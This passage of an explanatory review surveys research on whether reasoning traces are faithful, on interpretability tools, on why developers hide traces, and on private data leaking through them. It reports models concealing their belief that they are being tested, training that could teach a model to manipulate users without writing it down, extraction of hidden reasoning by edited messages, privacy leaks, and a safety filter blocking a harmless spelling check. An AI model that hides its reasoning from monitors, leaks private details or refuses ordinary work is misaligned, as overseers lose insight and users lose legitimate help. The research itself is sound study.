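It relies on a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation in the middle of the network will make the model write. For each layer $\ell$, the lens averages the effect of a small change there on the final layer $L$, at the same token and all later ones:

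$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words with probabilities. Wang and colleagues took pairs of traces on the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and found words that distinguished the faithful ones at each layer and each fifth of the trace. The detector measures how closely a new trace's activations match those words and how the match changes along the trace. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

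Wang and colleagues also compared the internal states with the words of the visible rationale. On one set of questions, the two followed more similar paths in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, particularly towards the end. The classifier uses only the internal states.

Across five sets of traces, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because one of the sets is 87.5% unfaithful, and a detector that labeled every trace unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time on that set. The best rival methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. Language models that read only the text averaged about 0.58 and 0.50, but they were small and had their reasoning turned off, so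 a stronger model might do much better.

An error rate of roughly one in four is too high for judging any single trace. The labels are a more basic problem. Those for one set come from a hint test, and those for the other four come from expert annotators. The annotators agreed closely, but they couldn't see the computation either, and Tutek and colleagues found that people's ratings of reasoning steps were a poor guide to which steps mattered. The detector can at best reproduce these judgments, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

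It is also hard to call the activations internal evidence, because most of the traces came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces through Qwen or Llama and recorded the activations there. For those traces, the activations show how a small model processes another model's text, not how the original model reached its answer. On the hint set, the small model may only have to register whether the text mentions the hint. The detector could still be useful, but it seems closer to a sophisticated text classifier than to a measurement of the reasoning behind the text.

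Wang and colleagues used the original lens, which also has flaws. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved version, which works mainly by discarding those positions, more reliably finds the intermediate concepts that a model uses.

### Translating activations into sentences

A more ambitious approach is to have a model describe activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The second, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the difference between $h$ and $R(V(h))$ small, so the description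 has to carry information about the activation.

Anthropic used these descriptions when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning, so a reader of the trace would miss it.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description of an activation could be plausible but unfaithful, and so mislead a reader just as a chain of thought can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main cases with other methods, and anyone relying on such descriptions would have to do the same.

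Anthropic's interpretability team has since prioritised tools of this kind. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that the team is moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

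Tools for examining a model's internals are urgent partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Internal tools could make up for some of this loss, but they require access to the network, so outsiders generally have to rely on developers to use them on closed models.

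## Whether written steps mislead their readers

Most people who read a model's reasoning can't inspect its activations or restart it from the middle of a trace. They have only the text, and one argument for withholding it is that it will mislead them:

1. The written steps may not show what produced the answer.
2. Readers assume that they do.
3. As a result, readers make worse decisions than they would with the answer alone.
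4. So developers should not show the steps.

The experiments with hints and altered traces support the first premise as long as it includes the word "may". Some failures on the hint test are ambiguous. Zaman and Srivastava found that, in some models, more than half of the flagged chains counted as faithful on other tests. The second and third premises are about people, so experiments on models alone can't establish them.

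Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call misplaced trust the core problem. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a static sign. If its chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for the wrong fault. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in building a model or dataset, and found that 244 presented the chains as a way to make the model interpretable. The share was higher in two areas where mistakes are dangerous: 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

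This survey shows how researchers describe their systems. "Interpretable" is an attractive word to put in a paper, so its use is weak evidence that any doctor or engineer relied on a chain of thought, let alone made a worse decision because of it. Barez and colleagues want people to verify chains of thought before treating them as explanations, but to keep using them for communication rather than withhold them.

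### What readers take the steps for

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written on school word problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if it were missing. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

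One question shows why the test was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the obvious choice, an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." People scored 20.9% on Qwen's traces, which is worse than guessing, possibly because they kept choosing the logically relevant sentence when the model didn't need it. The test shows that readers can't reconstruct how the text came about, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand its argument.

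In their restart experiments of September 2026, Du and colleagues found that language models are also bad at picking out the steps that mattered. Only 1.8% of steps in their main set were important, meaning they shifted the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Among the 0.5% of steps that trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a right one.

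These judges were not people, but Levy and colleagues' results give little reason to expect people to do better. "Important" here also means only that a step changed the odds of the model reaching its answer. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, a step can be essential to an argument and still score zero, because the model would have reached the same answer from any point. Someone checking a proof has to decide whether each line follows, and can do that without knowing which lines changed the odds.

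Readers can fail to reconstruct the process without believing that they have succeeded. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) come closer to measuring that belief in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people answers from DeepSeek-R1 with various kinds of accompanying text, and asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For R1's own traces, 56.5% of responses were positive. The figure was 83.0% for supporting arguments that a different model had written afterwards, which can't have played any part in producing the answer. So readers do often mistake a justification for an account of how the answer was reached, but they do it more with polished explanations than with raw traces.

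### Decisions with and without the steps

Palod and colleagues also tested whether the text led to worse decisions. They took problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who could follow the reasoning but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

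In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 308 people, using yes-or-no factual questions that most people get wrong. Half of the AI's answers were again wrong. The explanation was a paragraph of supporting facts after the answer, so this study is about justifications, not reasoning traces.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
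|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | The raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace made people accept more right answers and had no effect on how many wrong ones they accepted. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion better describes the effect of the one-sided argument. However, each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

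A weak trace also seems to have made people less likely to accept an answer. They accepted 35.6% of answers when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 86.7% when they found it helpful. Their judgements were also correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%).

Explanations in Kim and colleagues' study did make people accept more wrong answers. Whether that makes decisions worse overall depends on how often the model is right. If a fraction $p$ of its answers are right, and the explanation raises acceptance of right answers by $a$ and of wrong answers by $b$, the share of correct decisions changes by

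$$p\,a - (1-p)\,b.$$

Here $a$ is 11.0 points and $b$ is 4.6, so explanations help on balance whenever $p$ is above about 0.29. If a model is right 90% of the time, a bare answer is better only when accepting a wrong answer does more than 21 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true in parts of medicine, but rarely elsewhere. The calculation assumes that people respond to better models in the same way, which may not be true.

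Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, though the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, the two groups followed the diagnosis about equally often, 30.4% and 30.6% of the time.

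The headline figure makes the benefit look more certain than it is. GPT-4 was itself right on 80% of cases when it wrote out steps and 75% when it didn't. On cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the steps had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists to evaluate the advice. But the gap between the two groups was widest when the diagnosis was right and the explanation was wrong. In those cases, 94.0% followed the diagnosis with the steps and 81.2% followed it without them. The steps seem to have persuaded radiologists in general more than they helped them check the advice carefully, and persuasion helps when the model is usually right. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that showing steps to experts makes them diagnose worse.

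The third premise has more support when the reader knows something the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, they saw the same ratings of a candidate's education and experience as the AI. In the next 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered most for the outcome, and the researchers told them the AI couldn't see it. In every round, participants made a decision before getting the AI's advice and could then change their decision.

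In those later rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% if they saw a brief version and 81.7% if they saw a long one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2% with the reasoning hidden, 16.2% with the brief version and 15.0% with the long one. The groups that saw reasoning may have gained less partly because it had already slightly improved their decisions in the first half. The harm is small, but the experiment was well designed to detect it, and a warning about the missing information didn't prevent it.

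### Checking the steps on their merits

A model's written steps may prove that its answer is right even if nobody knows how the model reached it. Anyone can check the three divisions that give 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, whether or not the model used them. A reader who sees only "21" has to redo the problem or trust the answer.

This reply works for mathematics, code and anything else where valid steps are enough to establish the answer. It works much less well for judgement calls. When GPT-3.5 chose between two nurses, it cited skills and age. A reader could have confirmed every fact it mentioned without learning that the candidates' sex had decided the choice, and other true facts would have supported the other candidate.

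*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in a model's solutions. It showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5, some with a single planted error, in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. For direct answers the figures were 60.0% and 12.5%, although a direct answer has few places to put an error. When the model first wrote an explicit plan, people located only 57.1% of errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions, yet this was the most popular format. Each figure rests on fewer than 50 judgements. The solutions also averaged only about four steps, while a real trace can run to thousands of tokens.

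Readers find omissions harder to notice than errors in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario, together with the model's reasoning. Readers flagged 69.0% of chains with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that skipped a premise. They also flagged 15.5% of sound chains. A confident tone made them flag fewer errors. A careful reader could in principle spot a skipped premise because it leaves a gap in the argument, but an influence that the trace never mentions, like the professor's hint, leaves no such gap.

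Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict trusted the system more and flagged fewer errors. The researchers infer that agreement replaces scrutiny, but it could equally be that people who noticed an error sensibly lowered their opinion of the verdict. Since everyone saw some reasoning, the study can't show whether a verdict alone would have been better.

With agents, the record of steps can itself be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of people using an AI agent that browses the web. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, when it had put in only two. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Each study had only 12 participants,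 but these mistakes are what we would expect if written steps mislead their readers.

### Better displays than a bare answer

Even if all three premises were true, they would justify removing the steps only if nothing else worked better, and in two of the studies something did. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when given links to sources than when given only the answer. Arguments on both sides had the same effect in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though the small groups make that result less certain. Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers shown only the answer "yes" would not have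 seen the figures that contradict it.

Other designs have mixed results. *Graphionale* (2026) compared written reasoning with the same kind of reasoning drawn as a graph. Graphs reduced over-trust on verbal problems, although people preferred text for these. On visual puzzles, people preferred graphs, but the graphs made their trust less accurate. Developers who choose a display by user preference may well choose a bad one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

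Software could also label doubtful steps, as the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) does, but the labels would need to be reliable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in reasoning, with and without a reference answer. The reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but there was no evidence that it helped the models find bad reasoning behind a right answer. When the researchers supplied a false reference that conflicted with a sound trace, the share of these traces that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the models marked a step in the middle as wrong. Such a label would leave a user worse informed than the trace alone would.

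Summaries are the usual substitute for a trace, but they don't solve the problem. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries of Claude's reasoning shown to users are about a fifth as long as the reasoning itself, and that one covered only how to format the answer. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment used a version of Gemini's reasoning already streamlined to resemble what commercial products display, and shortening it further didn't reduce its influence. Asking the model for an explanation afterwards may be even worse, since the models that Hao and colleagues tested seldom disclosed the reasons planted in their traces.

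### Which kinds of withholding the argument supports

The argument is about what a reader sees, so it doesn't justify switching reasoning off or replacing it with latent reasoning. Both practices also take the text away from the developer, who could instead hide it from users by not displaying it.

This evidence gives some support to hiding the trace, but only if the user doesn't get a summary instead. The answer would also have to come without a justification, since the one-sided explanations did more harm in these studies than the raw traces. A developer would need to both hide the trace and forbid steps in the answer. That suits only reasoning models, which can still work through the problem in the trace.

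The case for withholding the steps is strongest for people like the hiring managers, who know something relevant that the model doesn't and can't test its reasoning. It is weak for a programmer or a mathematics student, who can check the steps and may need them to spot a wrong answer.

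## Why developers withhold reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It did not list the risk of misleading readers. The monitoring argument depends on the trace being "faithful and legible", which is nearly the opposite of the worry that written steps give readers a false picture.

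OpenAI did not explain what it meant by user experience or competitive advantage. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean stopping rivals from training their models on o1's reasoning. User experience is harder to interpret, because many people like watching a model reason. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that seeing the chain of thought live had usually been the "aha" moment for people the company briefed before o1's release. OpenAI had just started to show o3-mini's reasoning in more detail, though still not the raw text (Mezha.Media, *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail*, 2025). But raw traces can be long and confusing, and Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

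### Hiding the trace to keep it informative

To illustrate the monitoring argument, suppose a model that sells insurance writes in its trace, "The customer is anxious, so I'll exaggerate the risk of flooding." A monitor that reads the trace can catch this even if the sales pitch looks innocent. OpenAI gave manipulation of the user as an example of what it might one day look for in traces.

The company could also penalise the model during training whenever such a sentence appeared. The model might then stop exaggerating, or it might keep exaggerating without writing about it. The monitor could not tell from the trace which had happened. OpenAI therefore concluded that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought.

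OpenAI trains its models to keep some things out of their answers. It did not apply that training to the reasoning trace, so the trace may contain those things, and the company did not want users to see them. It therefore hid the raw trace and showed a summary. It acknowledged that this had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

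The argument for hiding traces to keep them informative is reasonable, but hiding them isn't strictly necessary. Traces stay informative because the company doesn't train on them, and it could publish them and still not train on them. Hiding them mainly removes a temptation to do so. If users could read the traces, they would complain about rude or alarming passages, and the easiest response would be to train the model not to write them. The drawback is that outsiders can't check hidden traces for signs that the company has trained on them after all.

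The same announcement describes training that is hard to reconcile with this policy. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and reported that putting its policies into the chain of thought made the model more robust. On one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, o1-preview scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. The training and the policy are compatible if OpenAI showed the model how to reason about the rules but never penalised a trace for its contents. But a model that has learned to discuss the rules may do so whether or not they determine its answer, so its trace is not quite "unaltered", as the argument requires.

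In March 2026, OpenAI reaffirmed its commitment not to directly optimise the traces of its leading models, The Decoder reported. Training a model to write shorter or more readable traces, which users would presumably like, could stop the traces from reflecting its reasoning. In the same month, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* welcomed evidence that models have little control over what their traces contain.

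But in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concluded that OpenAI's models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. If that is right, the monitoring argument for hiding traces will weaken over time, while the competitive argument will not.

### The reasons in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a shorter account. The October 2025 version says OpenAI hides chains of thought "for competitive reasons" and because they may include "unaligned content", such as reasoning about possible answers that would break OpenAI's rules. It doesn't mention monitoring or user experience, but the omission may mean little because the passage is only two sentences inside a definition.

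OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then. In August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning (*Model Release Notes*), and on 29 October it reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version and the old "philosophically and practically similar". Both reasons therefore probably remain, though such a general judgement is weak evidence about one definition. OpenAI's current models still return at most a summary of their reasoning.

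### Encrypted reasoning at Anthropic

In its documentation for programmers, Anthropic cites misuse as its main reason for withholding the raw trace. No setting returns the trace, and the company says its summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse".

Anthropic's newer models leave out even the summary by default. Anthropic says the answer starts to appear sooner this way, because the server doesn't have to send any reasoning text. The customer still pays for every token of the hidden reasoning.

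Anthropic also tries to stop people from obtaining the reasoning through the answer. Several recent Claude models may refuse a request to include their internal reasoning in the answer, and the refusal carries the label "reasoning_extraction".

For people who want to follow an agent's work, Anthropic offers progress updates instead. In these short notes, the model reports what it has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes the notes as written for the person watching rather than as reasoning, and the customer receives a summary of each one. The updates help people keep track of a task, but there is little reason to expect them to mention an influence that the model would leave out of its answer.

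The strictest measures date from 2026. Claude keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software has to send back the whole conversation each time, including the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's server decrypts the reasoning so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people exploited this by editing the messages before the encrypted reasoning to get Claude to print the reasoning.

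Anthropic now checks that customers send the reasoning back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails unless the customer chooses to have the affected reasoning removed. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four older models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse in new accounts. On some models, encrypted reasoning also works only in the account that created it or a linked account.

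The changes are mainly meant to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic describes distillers who work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. It argues that the resulting models can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. This is a real safety argument, but the same policy also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so the policy is little evidence of which matters more to the company.

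### Google and the open-weight models

Google also gives users summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning in place of the raw text. The developer of an open-weight model can't withhold the raw text, because anyone who downloads and runs the model can read everything it writes.

Ronacher uses GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, to show how reasoning is separated from the answer. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, followed by its reasoning, and then a marker that opens a "final" channel, followed by its answer. Software uses the markers to send the two parts to different places. Apart from the markers, the reasoning is ordinary text that the model has learned to put in the analysis channel.

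When OpenAI released the open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it let the public read their raw reasoning traces. This suggests that concern about unaligned content is not enough by itself to make OpenAI withhold traces, and that competition is a significant reason it withholds them for its best models. The comparison is imperfect because a business that builds a product on an open-weight model can hide the traces from its own users, and takes on some of the responsibility if it shows them.

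### Instructions from app builders

Businesses that build products on these models usually can't control the trace, but they can tell the model what to put in its reply, for example with the instruction "do not explain your reasoning step by step".

Published examples of such instructions mostly concern format and length. The sample prompt in OpenAI's developer guide, "Return only the code in your reply", suits replies that go straight into a file or another program. OpenAI notes in the *Model Spec* that output consumed by software typically has to follow a precise format. A program that expects a number will fail if it receives a paragraph. Anthropic's example of a request with thinking turned off is "Summarize this article in one sentence", which asks for a short answer and needs little reasoning.

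Developers can also tell a model to withhold its reasoning to keep a rule secret. For example, a furniture shop might tell its assistant to offer 15% off to any customer who threatens to cancel, and not to explain its reasoning, because the shop doesn't want customers to learn the rule. Another shop might tell its assistant not to explain its reasoning because its customers read on their phones and dislike long replies.

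Whether the instruction is good enough depends largely on its purpose. If the shop wants brevity, an explanation that slips through once in a hundred conversations does no harm. If it wants secrecy, one slip may be enough, because a customer can post the rule online. In that case, the shop would do better to keep the rule out of the model's prompt and have ordinary software decide on the discount. There are also more reliable ways to control format than an instruction, such as Anthropic's structured outputs, which constrain the reply to a set form.

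Saving money is a weaker reason to withhold explanations than it seems, because developers also pay for a reasoning model's trace. If a model writes a trace of 2,000 tokens, an explanation of 300 and an answer of 50, forbidding the explanation cuts billed output tokens by about 13%. Anthropic advises customers who want to spend less to lower the effort setting instead, which also shortens the trace. For a model with no separate trace, the same instruction would save about 86%, but it would remove the steps the model writes to work out its answer.

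### Five kinds of leakage

Developers use words such as "misuse" and "private information" for several different problems. Sorting these problems by what is revealed makes it easier to see which kind of withholding could help.

| What gets out | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | A trace in a shared transcript mentions a patient's illness | The patient |
| Confidential instructions | A trace quotes the furniture shop's discount rule | The shop |
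| Unfiltered content | A trace sketches a dangerous method before the model refuses to give it | The public, and the developer's reputation |
| Know-how for distillation | Thousands of traces show a rival's model how to work through hard problems | The developer |
| Reasoning that spills into the reply | Scratch work appears in the middle of an answer | The user, and anyone whose secrets the scratch work contains |

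Anthropic's first reason for tying encrypted reasoning to an account is to protect personal data. Someone who reviews a transcript before sharing it can't read the encrypted part, so they can't remove private information from it. The risk comes from other people getting the text, since the user often supplied the data and learns nothing from seeing it again.

**Confidential instructions** are a problem because a model often serves both a business and its users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* points out that users may not know what the business has told the model and may have different goals from the business. These instructions are likely to appear in a trace, since restating them can help the model work out what to do. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a summary of the o1 launch, also lists the exposure of unrequested information as a reason for hiding the trace.

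**Unfiltered content** appears in reasoning traces because developers choose not to train them. It is the only kind of leakage developers accept on purpose, and they do so to keep the traces useful for monitoring. In some cases, Anthropic goes further than summarising and returns parts of Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form for safety reasons.

**Know-how for distillation** differs from the other kinds because a single trace reveals very little of it. A rival needs many traces, so Anthropic can fight distillation by looking for patterns across accounts. Showing one customer a trace about their own spreadsheet does the company almost no harm.

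Reasoning that appears in a model's reply is often there by accident, and turning reasoning off can cause this. A model that has learned to work through problems in writing may do so elsewhere when it can't use the usual place. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal tags in its visible output when thinking is disabled. Ronacher reports that some older models, when unable to think in the usual place, wrote their reasoning into computer commands whose output was discarded.

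Hiding the reasoning trace is most useful for keeping unfiltered content from users and making distillation harder. It protects confidential instructions less well, because the model can still repeat them in its reply or the summariser can pass them on. Anthropic reports that switching reasoning off in Opus 5 can make leaks more likely. These are expectations based on how the systems work, and only tests can show how much leaks in practice.

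### What users object to

On the day OpenAI released o1, Willison objected to its hidden trace because he was paying for reasoning tokens he couldn't read. OpenAI suggested allowing for around 25,000 of them per request. If a model used them all and then wrote a 500-token answer, 98% of the billed output would be hidden from the customer. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that the company now reports how many of the billed tokens were internal reasoning. This makes costs easier to predict, but a customer still can't tell whether the model used the tokens to work on the problem or to repeat itself.

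Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to change suppliers. A conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 contains encrypted reasoning that only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read, so a customer who switches to Claude Opus 5.5 partway through loses it. Customers who switch to another company's model also lose it. Anthropic's new checks add work even for customers who stay, because many programs shorten long conversations by rewriting older messages, which can now cause an error.

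Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, sees nothing necessarily wrong with OpenAI keeping its traces secret, but he objects to how the company markets its newer Responses API. Under the older interface, customers send back the conversation themselves, so they can't include reasoning they never received. The Responses API avoids this problem. Goedecke calls it "a bit underhanded" to promote the API as faster and easier when its real purpose is to work around the hidden traces.

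Efforts to protect traces may also interfere with harmless work. Ronacher couldn't use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to check the spelling of his article on reasoning traces, because the request triggered safety filters. He used Kimi, an open-weight model, instead.

The most serious objection is that withholding reasoning makes prompts harder to debug. Willison called it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt and not see how the model had evaluated it. Anthropic implicitly accepts that reasoning text has this use. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed, and the company describes them as particularly helpful for people improving their prompts.

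The evidence that traces can be unfaithful does little to weaken this objection. A programmer whose invoices come out wrong may only need to see the line "the user wants the total before tax" to know that the model misread the request. The trace can be useful for this even if it omits other influences on the answer. A summary might include the line too, but the programmer can't count on it, because the model that writes the summary has no information about which detail the programmer is looking for.

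## Tests of what reasoning text leaks, and whether instructions stop it

Private data leaks through a reasoning trace only if a model writes it there and someone who shouldn't see it reads the trace. Most tests measure only how often models write private data in their traces. Models do this often, and in most studies telling them not to has made little difference.

### An age and a restaurant booking

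Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions. They wrote eight scenarios for an AI assistant, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. For each combination, the assistant saw the person's whole profile and had to decide whether to share one detail. For example, it should share the person's age with a doctor but not with a restaurant. The researchers told the assistant to write placeholders instead of real details while it reasoned.

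The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its traces, and the others did so in about 1% or fewer. Real details appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and six of the models had rates of roughly half. The lowest rate, 19%, was for s1-32B, but it may understate how much that model leaks, because s1-32B also continued reasoning in its answer most often.

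Green and colleagues read 100 of the leaking traces. About three-quarters of the leaks restated one detail, as in "The user's age is 34." Deciding whether to share a detail seldom requires restating it. For example, whether a restaurant should learn someone's age doesn't depend on what the age is.

Reasoning also slipped into the answers, in 5.55% of cases on average and 26.4% for s1-32B. DeepSeek-R1 once used the placeholder correctly and refused to give the user's age, but then began reasoning again in its answer and wrote that the user was 41. The researchers counted slips by searching for phrases that usually open a trace, such as "Okay,", so the figures include slips that revealed nothing private. When they read 100 answers that did leak private data, slips accounted for only about 9% of them. The most common cause, at about 40%, was that the model misjudged what the situation called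 for, and hiding the trace can't prevent those leaks.

Attackers may also be able to extract a hidden trace. When Green and colleagues tricked models into repeating their reasoning, 24.7% of attempts revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the prompt did not. But they tested only open models, without the protections that companies such as Anthropic put around their traces.

They then tried anonymising the traces. Another model replaced each private detail with a placeholder, and the original model then answered from the cleaned trace. The answers became slightly more private, by 3.13 percentage points on average, but the models also shared fewer of the details they should have, a drop of 8.13 points. Two models dropped by 15 points on this measure, while DeepSeek-R1 rose by 5. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B took personal details from the prompt even when their traces contained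 something different, so the placeholders had little effect on what they shared. For these two models, copying the details into the trace seems to have served little purpose.

### Steps in the reply, and filters to catch leaks

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, March 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. Each prompt contained an invented personal detail, such as an email address or a credit card number, and asked for it either plainly or with a demand for step-by-step reasoning. The models had instructions not to repeat personal data. On average, they leaked the detail in 52.3% of runs with the plain request and 86.3% with the step-by-step one. Llama 3.3's leak rate for email addresses rose from 1% to 100%.

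The steps were part of the reply, so this result mainly supports forbidding steps in the answer, not hiding the reasoning trace. The 34-point rise probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because the step-by-step prompt also required a form with a field for the final answer, which could push a model to supply the detail.

Limiting the length of the reasoning did little to reduce leakage in most models. Their leakage jumped as soon as they could reason at all and then levelled off. In o3, however, leakage rose from almost nothing with a limit of 138 tokens to 53% with a limit of 1,035. Ahrend and colleagues attribute this to short limits cutting off its responses, so it is weak evidence that brief reasoning is safer.

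They also compared filters that check text for personal data before anyone sees it:

- fixed rules, such as treating an "@" as a sign of an email address
- a simple classifier trained on examples
- GLiNER2, a small model that picks out names, numbers and similar items
- a language model acting as judge

The main score weighted leaks by the harm they might do, with 1 for a name, 3 for a phone number and 9 for a credit card number. Claude Opus as judge caught the most leaks overall, but GLiNER2 had the best weighted score (0.84, compared with 0.74) because it was better at catching the most sensitive data. No filter was best for every model. The Opus judge scored 0.998 on Llama's output but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's, where the fixed rules did best with 0.637, so a developer has to test a filter on the model whose output it will check.

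### Fewer leaks in answers, more in total

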